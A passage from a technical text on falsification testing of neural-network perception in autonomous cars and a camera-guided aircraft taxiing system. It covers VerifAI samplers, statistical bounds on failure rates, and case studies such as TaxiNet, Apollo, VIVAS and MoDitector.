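1. The sampler, the algorithm that chooses the next point in the semantic feature space, picks a value for each external parameter.
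2. Scenic fills in the remaining random values, and VerifAI sends the finished scene to the simulator.
3. The simulator runs the scene with the real perception network and controller in the loop, and returns a record of the run.
4. A monitor computes the robustness value $\rho$ of the run from the temporal-logic specification.
5. If $\rho$ is negative, VerifAI stores the scene in an error table.
6. The sampler receives $\rho$ and, if it uses feedback, takes it into account for the next choice.

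VerifAI and the simulator exchange only scenes and records over a network connection, which makes it fairly easy to attach a different simulator.

The traffic-cone failure mentioned earlier came from this loop. The car under test had to steer around a broken-down car marked off by cones, and it began its lane change when the network estimated that the cones were less than 15 m away. The search varied the positions and orientations of all objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. When the network missed the cones, the car changed lanes too late and crashed. Dreossi and colleagues report that samplers using the robustness value found such scenes efficiently, but they don't say how many simulations they ran or compare these samplers with random sampling.

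### Choosing the next scene

VerifAI offers several samplers. They differ mainly in how much they learn from earlier runs.

**Uniform sampling** draws every parameter at random from its range, without using the results of earlier simulations. It suits simulations that take little compute and is easy to run on many computers at once. It is also the simplest way to estimate how often failures occur.

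**Halton sampling**, the evenly spread sequence from the brake studies, also does not use earlier results to choose new points. It suits a first survey of a few parameters. With many parameters, its early points cover the space poorly. For example, the ninth and tenth parameters use the bases 23 and 29, so their first 22 points are (1/23, 1/29), (2/23, 2/29) and so on, all on one straight line.

**Cross-entropy sampling** changes the distribution as it goes. It draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest robustness values, and shifts probability towards them. In an invented example, the only parameter is brightness, divided into four equal intervals that start with equal probabilities. The sampler draws 20 scenes and keeps the five with the lowest $\rho$. It then looks for the distribution $q$ that minimises

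$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} \log q(x_i),$$

where $x_1$ to $x_5$ are the five worst scenes. This quantity is the cross-entropy, and minimising it makes those five scenes as probable as possible. For a distribution over intervals, the solution is each interval's share of the five. To avoid overreacting to a small batch, the sampler averages this solution with the old distribution.

| Brightness | Old probability | Share of the five worst scenes | New probability |
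|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.425 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.225 |

The next batch will contain more dark scenes. Without the averaging, the third interval's probability would drop to zero after a single batch, and the search would never return to it. The method suits simulations that can be run hundreds or thousands of times and whose failures cluster in one part of the space.

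**Bayesian optimisation** builds a statistical model of the robustness value itself. The usual model, a Gaussian process, predicts $\rho$ for any scene that nobody has simulated and attaches a standard deviation to the prediction. With $\mu(x)$ for the prediction and $\sigma(x)$ for the standard deviation, a common rule is to simulate the scene that minimises

$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ favours unexplored scenes. Suppose that $\kappa = 2$ and there are three candidates. Scene A has a prediction of 2 m with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, scene B has 5 m with 3 m, and scene C has 8 m with 1 m. Their scores are 1, −1 and 6, so the algorithm simulates B. A has the lower prediction, but B is uncertain enough that it could plausibly be a failure. The algorithm then adds the result to its data and updates the model.

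This takes more computation per choice, which is worthwhile when one simulation takes minutes or hours. It works best with few parameters and a robustness value that changes smoothly. With perception networks, the value often doesn't change smoothly, since a slight change in brightness can turn a detection into a miss and make $\rho$ jump.

A later addition treats the search as a choice between slot machines. According to VerifAI's *Multi-Objective Falsification*, a page of the toolkit's manual, this multi-armed bandit sampler reduces the influence of the first few results. The standard version of its rule gives each interval a score equal to its share of failures so far plus a bonus for having had few runs:

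$$\frac{f_j}{n_j} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n_j}}.$$

Here $f_j$ is the number of failures in interval $j$, $n_j$ the number of runs there, and $N$ the total number of runs. After 100 runs, an interval with 2 failures in 20 runs scores about 0.78 and one with no failures in 4 runs scores about 1.52, so the sampler tries the less-tested interval next.

*Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with SCENIC and VERIFAI* (Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues, 2021) extended the two tools so that the bandit sampler also supports several specifications at once. The tester supplies a partial ordering of the specifications, for example ranking collision avoidance above lane keeping but leaving lane keeping and smooth braking unranked. A single robustness value would hide these differences, because the minimum of several margins shows only the worst one.

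The same extension runs simulations in parallel, with five worker processes by default, according to VerifAI's *Running Falsification in Parallel*. If a run takes 30 seconds, 4,000 runs take about 33 hours on one process and at best 6.7 hours on five. Samplers that use feedback gain somewhat less, because they have to choose new scenes before the runs in progress have finished.

### What happens as parameters multiply

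A grid quickly becomes impractical as parameters are added. With five steps per parameter, three parameters give 125 scenes, while 23 give about 12 million billion. Uniform sampling isn't affected by parameters that have no effect on the failure. If a failure requires three particular parameters each to fall in a certain fifth of their range, a random scene has a 1 in 125 chance of failing, whether the scene has three parameters or 23. But random sampling finds fewer failures when they depend on many parameters. If ten must each fall in a certain half of their range, only about one scene in 1,024 fails.

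Feedback can help here, but the extra parameters also make it harder to use. A Gaussian process needs more runs before its predictions are useful. Cross-entropy sampling often keeps a separate distribution for each parameter, which takes little compute but ignores combinations. Suppose a network fails equally often on dark scenes with a near car and on bright scenes with a distant one. The failures are evenly split between dark and bright and between near and far, so neither distribution changes and the search gets no better at finding them.

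### Reading the error table

Each row of the error table is a counterexample, and each column is a scene parameter. In this invented table, distance and brightness run from 0 to 1.

| Distance | Brightness | Colour of the car behind | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.31 | orange | −1.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.39 | orange | −0.8 |
| 0.40 | 0.52 | white | −2.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.58 | orange | −0.5 |

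For parameters with no natural order, such as colour, VerifAI finds the most common values, here orange. For numerical parameters, it uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the rows vary most. In this table that direction is about (0.73, 0.69), and it accounts for 99.5% of the variation in distance and brightness. The four failures lie almost on a line, with the missed car farther away in brighter scenes. An engineer can then generate new scenes along that line for retraining, or have the sampler search there.

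Four rows are too few to trust, but a longer table can also mislead, because it contains only failures and their pattern depends partly on which scenes the sampler generated. If 90% of the simulated scenes had an orange car, about 90% of the failures would have one too, even if colour made no difference. To tell whether colour contributes to the failures, an engineer has to compare them with the safe runs from the same search.

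### How the samplers compare with other falsifiers

The yearly ARCH competition has compared falsification tools since 2017. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results from eight tools, with ten trials per requirement and at most 1,500 simulations per trial. It also includes uniform random search as a baseline. VerifAI did not take part. The test systems include an automatic transmission, a pacemaker and a line of five cars. Some have neural-network controllers, but none has a camera, so the results cover search algorithms but not perception.

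Khandait and colleagues don't name a best method. When the format of the input signals was fixed, random search found a violation in all ten trials for about half of the requirements, sometimes within a handful of runs. It did badly where a violation needs an unusual combination of inputs. For example, one requirement is that the car with the automatic transmission must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random search never found a violation in ten trials. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found one in every trial, after about 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs, found one on the first simulation in every trial.

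The language model's success is less surprising given its prompt, which contained the requirement and the real names of the signals. Someone who reads "throttle", "brake" and "speed" will try full throttle and no brake. The benchmarks are also public, so they may have been in GPT-5's training data. It is unclear how well such a tool would search a scene space where nobody knows in advance which scenes the network will get wrong.

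In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2026), Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues describe an experiment that is closer to a perception problem. Their simulated car steers with a neural network that receives images from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The search places three round obstacles on a winding track and looks for a layout that makes the car crash. They tested eight algorithms on three track lengths, with 20 attempts each.

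Their own method keeps a tree of scenes it has already simulated. It picks a promising scene, moves some obstacles, and simulates the result. If the car first senses the change halfway along the track, the simulator restarts from that moment instead of from the beginning. One version, "simplified RRT", adapts a standard algorithm for planning robot movements. The table gives the average effort before the first crash.

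| Algorithm | Tests, short track | Tests, medium track | Tests, long track | Control steps, long track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 84 | 182 | 240 | 21,726 |
| Genetic algorithm | 96 | 193 | 211 | 19,357 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 59 | 123 | 156 | 14,411 |
| Simplified RRT | 57 | 96 | 110 | 7,518 |

On the long track, simplified RRT needed less than half as many tests as uniform sampling and about a third as much simulation. These savings are useful but far less than tenfold, and the averages are noisy. With uniform sampling, the number of tests before the first crash has a standard deviation about equal to its mean, so the mean of 20 attempts on the long track has a standard error of about 54 tests. Bayesian optimisation needed 84 fewer tests than uniform sampling on that track, which could be partly luck, although it beat uniform sampling on all three tracks. Elimelech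 and colleagues used the default settings for Bayesian optimisation, and tuning might have improved it. They do not claim that their method will always do better than the others.

Dreossi and colleagues call VerifAI's cross-entropy sampling active because it uses feedback, but Elimelech and colleagues call the method passive because it doesn't build a model of the robustness value.

### What a search without failures shows

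Suppose that a tester draws $n$ scenes independently from one fixed distribution, simulates them all, and finds no failure. If a random scene fails with probability $\theta$, the chance of this result is $(1-\theta)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $\theta$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
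|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% |

If the true failure rate were above the bound, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. After 4,000 runs without a failure, the system could still fail in one out of every 1,333 scenes. The count applies to only one version of the software. If an engineer finds a failure at run 3,000, fixes it and carries on, the earlier runs tested a different system.

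For the competition's speed requirement, ten trials of random search amount to 15,000 runs without a violation, which gives an upper bound of 0.02% on the failure rate under the tester's distribution. The true rate is probably below that, because random signals almost never hold the throttle open and leave the brake alone for long enough. But a driver could do this on purpose at any time, so the bound doesn't show that the failure is hard to cause or rare in use.

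The distribution therefore matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose a network fails in 20% of the darkest scenes and never elsewhere. If those scenes make up a quarter of the tests but only 2% of real driving, the failure rate is 5% in the tests and 0.4% in real driving. Every `Range` and `require` in a Scenic program changes the distribution of test scenes, and testers usually choose them to cover interesting cases rather than to match traffic.

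#### Why feedback breaks the estimate

A sampler that uses feedback changes the distribution it draws from. In the cross-entropy example, the updated distribution gives the darkest interval a probability of 0.425. Suppose the tester then holds this distribution fixed and runs 200 scenes. About 85 fall in the darkest interval, and if 20% of those fail, there are 17 failures. The raw failure rate is therefore 8.5%, although the rate under the original distribution is 5%.

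Importance weights correct this. Each failure counts in proportion to how much more or less often the scene would have appeared originally, which here gives 0.25/0.425, or about 0.59:

$$\frac{17 \times 0.25/0.425}{200} = \frac{10}{200} = 5\%.$$

If the search continues to adapt, each run needs the weight that applied when the sampler drew it.

The same reasoning applies when a search with a biased sampler finds no failures. The updated distribution draws scenes with a brightness between 0.5 and 0.75 half as often as the original did. All remaining failures could be in that interval, so the upper bound on the failure rate from 200 runs without failures doubles from 1.5% to 3%. If the sampler had given that interval zero probability, no number of such runs would bound the failures in it. Bayesian optimisation normally selects one scene at a time by a fixed rule instead of drawing from a distribution,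 so there are no weights to apply.

This distinction matters for one of VerifAI's results. Dreossi and colleagues tested a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 settings. If they drew the settings independently at random, the estimated failure rate is 3.8%, with a 95% margin of about 1.2 percentage points. But they describe the sampling in the text as guided by the training reward, and in the plot's caption as random. If the reward did guide the search, 3.8% measures how productive the search was and doesn't estimate how often the controller fails.

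Halton points aren't random either, but a Halton search that finds no failures gives a different kind of guarantee. A box that contains no points can't have a volume greater than the discrepancy, the measure of unevenness introduced earlier. The search therefore rules out any larger box made up entirely of failures, but failures could still be scattered in small pockets, like the isolated misdetections in the brake studies.

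Part-X was the only tool in the 2026 competition that calculated bounds from a statistical model instead of from a count of independent runs. It divides the input space into regions, fits Gaussian processes to the robustness values in them, and estimates the share of the space that contains failures. For one requirement on the gap between the last two of the five cars, Part-X found no violation and gave an upper bound of zero, but CRLFal found violations in eight of ten trials. For another requirement, Part-X gave an upper bound of zero even though it had found a violation in every trial. The failures may occupy a very small volume, but an upper bound of zero does not show that a system is safe. Khandait and colleagues report these figures without analysing them in depth.

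### Does scenario-based testing lack a statistical foundation?

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) that the problem goes beyond any one sampler. The car industry has largely turned to testing selected, difficult scenarios because proving safety by distance driven would take millions or billions of miles. Zhao and colleagues object that this practice has no principled rule for when to stop testing and no estimate of the remaining risk. They add that nobody has shown that it improves safety more than random driving does, and that nobody has a rigorous way to convert a simulator's realism into a level of risk.

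Their proposed measure is the probability of failure per scenario, where the scenarios follow the distribution that the car meets in operation. If a tester divides driving into types such as motorway merging and night-time crossings, the overall rate is

$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i \, Op_i,$$

with $\theta_i$ for the failure rate within type $i$ and $Op_i$ for the share of driving that belongs to that type. Tests of selected scenarios can supply the first number. They can't supply the second, which needs data about real traffic. Coverage scores don't fill the gap, since they measure how much of the space the tests have reached and not how likely a failure is.

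Zhao and colleagues also question whether finding more bugs makes a car safer. They cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these could improve safety less than fixing one common fault. An optimiser that minimises $\rho$ doesn't favour common faults, because the robustness value measures how badly a run went, not how often such runs occur.

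To compare the two kinds of testing, they assume a system with a single fault, which the engineers remove completely once a test reveals it. Two invented cases show how their formulas work. In both, the tester has 1,000 tests and ten scenario types, and the fault causes a failure in 0.05% of all driving.

| Where the fault occurs | Chance that 1,000 random tests miss it | Chance that 100 tests of each type miss it |
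|---|---|---|
| In 5% of a type that makes up 1% of driving | 61% | 0.6% |
| In 0.1% of a type that makes up 50% of driving | 61% | 90% |

Selected scenarios work far better when the fault occurs in a rare type of situation, because they test that type much more often than ordinary driving would. They work worse when the fault occurs in a common type, because 900 of the 1,000 tests cover other types. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. Their model is simple, and real systems have many faults that engineers may fix only partly, but the model is enough to refute the claim that selected scenarios work better in general.

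Zhao and colleagues' criticism applies when someone uses a search without failures as evidence for release. It doesn't affect counterexamples, which need no statistical foundation however the search found them. Zhao and colleagues match scenario-based testing with debugging, and random testing with acceptance, the decision whether a product is good enough to release. A tester can meet part of their criticism by searching with feedback until no new failures appear, freezing the software, and then running a separate batch of independent scenes from a fixed distribution that resembles real driving. The $3/n$ bound holds for that batch. The hardest part is choosing the distribution, which changes with new roads and roadworks, and which Zhao and colleagues leave as an open problem.

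Even if the simulated scenes were distributed exactly as on the road, the simulator's error would remain. In an example with made-up numbers, Zhao and colleagues compare 17 near-misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) with 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). Part of this difference is chance and shrinks with more data. The rest is bias in the simulator, and more runs only make the estimate of the biased rate more precise. The upper bound of 0.075% from 4,000 runs without a failure therefore applies only to the failure rate in the simulator.

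## What has the search found in aircraft taxiing and driving software?

In the traffic-cone crash described earlier, the network SqueezeDet did not detect cones in front of an orange car, and the car under test changed lanes too late. Dreossi and colleagues built the scene in Webots, a robotics simulator. Their specification required the car to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot during the lane change. A conventional line detector, which uses no machine learning, kept the car in its lane until the network signalled a lane change. Only the network could send that signal, so the line detector could not have prevented the crash.

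The car's colour is a plausible cause, since orange cones stand out poorly against orange paint. However, the search varied other parameters too, and the single scene that Dreossi and colleagues show can't rule out another cause. They do not report repainting the car while keeping everything else the same. An aircraft study published a year later included this kind of check.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

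TaxiNet is an experimental system from Boeing that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A neural network estimates two values from each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing. The cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error is the angle between the aircraft and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns these two estimates into a steering angle.

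In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used VerifAI and the flight simulator X-Plane to search for failures in TaxiNet. For the first round of experiments, Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim the search at known gaps. They later learned the training details, trained their own version of the network, and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this second round, which agreed qualitatively with the first.

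Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft always stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many test runs started farther away than that, so Fremont and colleagues used a weaker requirement:

$$F_{[0,10]}\,G(|\text{CTE}| \le 1.5).$$

The symbol $F$, for "finally", means that at some moment in the first 10 seconds the aircraft must come within 1.5 m of the centreline and then stay there. Each run lasted 30 seconds. An aircraft that meets the requirement is within 1.5 m for the whole time from second 10 to second 30, so the robustness value simplifies to

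$$\rho = \min_{10 \le t \le 30}\,(1.5 - |\text{CTE}(t)|).$$

If the aircraft is 4 m from the centreline at second 20, the run scores −2.5 or lower, however well it went otherwise.

A Scenic program defined the semantic feature space, which had six parameters.

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance along the runway at the start | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Sideways distance from the centreline at the start | up to 8 m on either side |
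| Heading at the start | up to 30° off the centreline |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none in two thirds of runs, otherwise 25% to 100% |

Fremont and colleagues chose the ranges so that the aircraft could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds. Success was therefore possible at the start of every scene, unlike in some of the braking scenes. They also tried adding a tyre mark to the runway, but removed it because it had a negligible effect.

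They simulated more than 4,000 random scenes. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55.2% of the runs, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. Because the scenes were sampled at random, these figures estimate how often each outcome occurs under the program's distribution, with 95% margins of about 1.5 and 0.9 percentage points. That distribution is harsher than ordinary taxiing because about four in five runs start more than 1.5 m from the centreline.

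### How plots and a shadow test exposed the causes

Failures were so common that the search needed no feedback from earlier runs. Finding out why they happened was harder. To do this, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each parameter.

TaxiNet worked well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attributed to dim light. The robustness value was mostly even along the runway, except when the aircraft started between about 1,350 and 1,500 m. There it fell to around −30, which puts the aircraft more than 31 m from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the crossing obscured both the centreline and the edge markings.

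At 8 am TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did better under the clouds. Brightness could not explain the poor results on clear afternoons, because TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. The shadow was much fainter under clouds.

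To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a new Scenic program with a clear sky and a fixed starting position, in which only the time of day varied. They ran it once as usual and once with shadows switched off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly during the afternoon in the first run, but the fluctuations disappeared when shadows were off.

This is strong evidence because switching off shadows changes the image but not the aircraft's dynamics or the controller. The explanation for the early-morning failures rests only on the plots and images. Light at that hour is both dim and low-angled, and a plot against time can't separate the two effects. The explanation for the intersection failures is more convincing because they occurred at one place, where the images showed that the markings were missing.

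Some runs also failed at good times of day and far from the intersection. In several of these, the aircraft started at an extreme angle or a long way from the centreline.

### Was the network at fault?

These plots don't show whether the network or the controller caused the failures, so Fremont and colleagues reran the counterexamples, giving the controller the true cross-track and heading errors from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft met the requirement every time, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures.

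The method, called fault localisation, applies the optimistic abstraction from the brake studies to individual failures. If a run fails with the network's estimates but succeeds with the true values, and nothing else has changed, the failure depended on the network's errors. If the run had also failed with the true values, the engineers would have had to look at the controller.

The test does not show that the controller was as good as it could be. Suppose a shadow makes the network report, for half a second, that the aircraft is 6 m left of its true position. A controller that acts on every estimate would steer sharply to the right. One that rejects implausible estimates could ignore the report, because an aircraft can't move 6 m sideways between two images. Both controllers would pass when given true values, but only the first would fail because of this misdetection. An engineer could therefore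 fix the system by changing the controller, without retraining the network.

### Retraining the network

Fremont and colleagues chose to retrain, making three new training sets of the same size as the original and training a new network on each. For the first set, they drew random scenes from the Scenic program used in the search and rendered one image of each. For the second, they used the Halton sampler, which spreads its samples evenly. For the third, they changed the program so that half of the images came from the stretch of runway between 1,200 and 1,600 m, which contains the intersection, and 35% came from the first 400 m, where the retrained network also had difficulty.

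| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Halton scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Emphasis on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the random scenes, which did not target any known failure. The new training set covered the whole range of times, weather and positions. It came from the same Scenic program as the test runs, and this match probably accounts for part of the gain. Performance no longer depended on the time of day or the clouds. With about 4,000 runs per network, the difference between 82% and 83% could easily be chance, but the fall in the share of runs that left the runway, from 3.9% to 0.6%, is far too large to be chance.

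The network trained on Halton scenes still failed at the intersection, so the researchers made the third set, which had more images of it. With the network trained on this set, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the intersection any more, though it typically still strayed several metres from the centreline. Over the rest of the runway, this specialised network did worse than the other two retrained networks. The size of the training set was fixed, so each extra image of the intersection replaced an image of something else.

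Fremont and colleagues emphasised the intersection by hand, but VerifAI could also find this emphasis automatically. They ran the cross-entropy sampler, which shifts probability towards failures, on the network trained on random scenes. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler assigned about 79% of the probability to starts between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% to starts between 1,200 and 1,400 m, 5% to the first 200 m, and only about 1% to the rest of the runway. It concentrated on the places where the plots showed the worst performance.

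Using such failures to repair a network that had already been trained was harder. The researchers started with the network trained on random scenes, added 20% more images to its training and validation sets, and trained it for another 20 epochs, or passes through the data. They tried three kinds of extra image.

| Extra images | Runs that met the requirement |
|---|---|
| None (the starting network) | 82% |
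| More random scenes | 85% |
| Scenes from the cross-entropy sampler | 82% |
| Scenes near the intersection | 73% |

The images aimed at known failures helped less than ordinary ones, and the intersection images made the network considerably worse. The share of intersection images in the training set can't alone explain the drop to 73%. Adding them raised the share of images from the 200 m around the intersection from about 10% to 25%, but the specialised set from the earlier experiment, which gave the best result of all, also had about 25%. The network that fell to 73% also continued from earlier training instead of starting afresh, and its validation set contained extra intersection images. The study gives one result for each training set, so it is unclear how much the figures would vary if someone repeated the training.

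The idea of training on counterexamples comes from earlier work at Berkeley, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018). Dreossi and colleagues say it showed that adding misclassified images to a training set is an effective way to improve a network. They implemented the method in VerifAI and applied it to SqueezeDet with computer-generated road images, in one of which the network reported one car when there were two. An engineer can add failures to the training set by picking them at random from the error table or by choosing those most similar to one another, or can generate new images along the direction in which the failures vary most.

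The two results are compatible because the augmentation work measured detection in single images, while the TaxiNet study measured whether an aircraft stayed near the centreline for 20 seconds. During that time, the network's errors influenced the images it received next. The cow detector described earlier showed a similar gap between detection and behaviour. After retraining on misclassified images, it detected the obstacle sooner, but the car still hit it.

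Dreossi and colleagues also note that samplers without feedback are good for generating varied images, while samplers with feedback efficiently produce many similar failures. Variety was more useful for TaxiNet. The engineers could see from the counterexamples what was missing from the training data, but adding more images of the same kind did not reliably fix the network. Any retrained network also needs a new search over the whole space, since a test limited to the intersection would not have shown that the specialised network had become worse elsewhere.

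Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is too high for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was a simple prototype never intended for deployment. They completed only one round of searching, diagnosis and retraining.

### Misdetections in Baidu's Apollo

TaxiNet has one network and one controller, so replacing the network's output is easy. Driving software usually has more parts. A perception module detects objects, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module follows it. A crash can result from errors in several of these modules.

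*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* presents SimsV, a tool that searches for perception failures, then checks whether they lead to accidents. The test system was Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, connected to the LGSVL simulator. Apollo processed simulated camera and lidar data but no radar data, because LGSVL did not support radar for Apollo.

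SimsV starts with scenes with a single obstacle and changes them step by step. It can add or remove an obstacle, swap two obstacles, move one by a metre, rotate it by 90° or change its speed. After each five-second run, it compares Apollo's list of obstacles with the simulator's. It keeps a changed scene if Apollo misses more obstacles than before or, in another version of the search, if the scene activates parts of the neural networks that the previous scene did not.

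The researchers ran 1,200 such rounds, 600 of them with the camera and lidar together. In the 300 camera-and-lidar rounds guided by network activation, the median share of obstacles detected was 0.6, although each scene had at most three obstacles. In the median round, Apollo detected a car in 80% of the data frames but a pedestrian in only 30%. These figures come from scenes that the search selected, so they do not estimate how well Apollo detects pedestrians in ordinary traffic. The researchers compared the two kinds of guidance with each other, but not with random changes.

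The researchers then extended the most dangerous-looking runs to 45 seconds. They describe eight collisions, one unnecessary stop for a nonexistent obstacle, and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. (These add up to 13, although the paper gives the total as 11 rounds.)

They traced the causes by hand. In one run, Apollo turned left and hit a deer it had never detected. When they replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, there was no collision. Like the shadow test, this swap changed one feature of the scene, and the result supports the conclusion that the missed detection caused the crash. In the earlier case of intermittent detection, Apollo detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames during the four seconds before detection became reliable.

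Other accidents had mixed causes. Apollo sometimes planned a path very close to a pedestrian it had not detected, and the researchers blame both perception and planning for the collisions. They note that the path would have been dangerous even if Apollo had detected the pedestrian correctly, because the car may wobble when it turns at high speed. In the cases where the car ended up in the wrong place, Apollo detected a pedestrian late, slowed down, and then followed the pedestrian instead of waiting. Better perception or a better rule for what to do next might have prevented this. The researchers did not rerun these scenes with true obstacle positions, which would have shown how many of the accidents depended on perception.

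### Does bad weather reveal perception failures?

In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta (2025) use a different method to find difficult scenes. They start with a simplified mathematical model of three cars on a three-lane motorway. The car under test stays in the middle lane, and eight cells around it describe where the other two cars can be. A scenario consists of two successive arrangements of those cars, for example one ahead on the left and one beside on the right, followed by both directly ahead. With two cars, two moments and eight cells, there are $8^4 = 4{,}096$ possible scenarios, and the researchers selected 144 of them.

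For each scenario, a model checker, which analyses all behaviours of such a model, tests the claim that the scenario is impossible. It refutes the claim by producing a series of manoeuvres that leads to the scenario. VIVAS then translates these manoeuvres into instructions for the driving simulator CARLA. Each scenario ran in four kinds of weather and with three starting positions for the other cars, which makes 1,728 runs for each of four publicly available driving systems.

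| Driving system | Crashes into a car ahead | Runs that failed to reach the destination | Runs that followed the intended scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 253 | 229 | 816 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 228 | 230 | 610 |
| LAV | 222 | 743 | 231 |
| TCP | 19 | 1,020 | 235 |

TCP had by far the fewest crashes because it stopped whenever another car approached in the next lane. A search that checked only for collisions would have ranked it first. The systems drove at no more than 5 m/s (18 km/h), which is very slow for a motorway. Many runs also did not follow the intended scenario because the cars in CARLA behaved differently from those in the mathematical model.

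Changing the weather in CARLA tests perception indirectly, because it affects the camera images but not the lidar data or the grip of the tyres. If a system crashes more often in bad weather, the likely reason is how it processes the images. Adding up the published crash counts for each kind of weather gives 432 runs per cell.

| Driving system | Wet morning | Sunset | Clear noon | Rain at night |
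|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 67 | 55 | 69 | 62 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 61 | 59 | 58 | 50 |
| LAV | 55 | 60 | 51 | 56 |
| TCP | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

The crash totals offer little support for Goyal and colleagues' claim that adverse weather impairs perception and so occasionally leads to collisions. Interfuser crashed most often at clear noon, and TF++ crashed least often in rain at night. TCP crashed about twice as often in night rain as at noon, but with so few crashes the difference could be chance.

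The starting positions made a much larger difference. TF++ had 195 of its 228 crashes when the other cars started 4 m behind it, and Interfuser had 160 of its 253. From there, the other cars cut in more closely. The crashes could still be due to poor perception, since a car that cuts in closely may be harder to detect, or to the planner braking late.

One crash shows how hard it is to tell whether a perception error caused unsafe behaviour. In night rain, a car moved into Interfuser's lane at close range. Interfuser had correctly located the car ahead, but it kept accelerating and braked only after the impact. The same scenario did not end in a crash in the other three kinds of weather, which suggests that the camera images mattered. Repeated runs in the same weather would have shown whether the difference was chance, and a run with true positions would have tested perception directly.

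### Searching for crashes with a single faulty module

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for crashes caused by one chosen module, meaning that the module makes an error shortly before the crash and all the others work correctly. It tests Pylot, a modular driving system, in the CARLA simulator. Existing search tools rarely find such crashes. In six hours, AVFuzzer produced 98 crashes, of which nine involved errors in perception alone. BehAVExplor produced 265, of which six did. In most of the remaining crashes, several modules had made errors.

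MoDitector judges each module separately, based on the information that module received. For example, it counts a planning error only if the planned path runs into an object that perception and prediction had reported. The search favours scenes that bring the car close to a collision, with large errors in the chosen module and small errors in the others.

Across four types of driving scene, MoDitector found 55.3 perception-induced crashes, compared with 18.3 for the best of three other methods. For all four modules together, the totals were 216.7 and 79.0. The fractions presumably come from averaging repeated searches. These results show that a search can target crashes linked to perception rather than find them by chance among other crashes.

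How strong that link is depends on the definition of a perception error. For $N$ detected objects at distances $d_n$, within a range of $D$ metres, the published formula is

$$\delta = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{D-d_n}{D}\,\text{IoU}_n.$$

IoU ("intersection over union") measures how well the detected box overlaps the true one, from 0 to 1. MoDitector counts an error when $\delta$ exceeds a threshold. The weighting is meant to give nearby objects more influence, but it also increases the error with distance, even when detection is perfect. With a range of 50 m, a perfectly detected car at 25 m gives an error of 0.5, while a car at 5 m with an IoU of 0.6 gives 0.46. As written, the sum also leaves out any object that the network misses completely.

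Even with a better formula for scoring errors, an error before a crash may not have caused it. The score averages over all objects, so a badly placed box around a car in another lane also raises it. Wang and colleagues exclude crashes in which another module made a measurable error, which is more systematic than tracing causes by hand. But their definition does not require rerunning the simulation with true object positions, which is how the cause was established for TaxiNet.

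### When there is no perception output to replace

Substituting true values also requires a point in the software where perception ends and planning begins, which some newer driving systems lack. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) studies vision-language-action models, single large models that turn camera images into a planned path. As its title indicates, the paper places the fault between perception and action rather than in perception.

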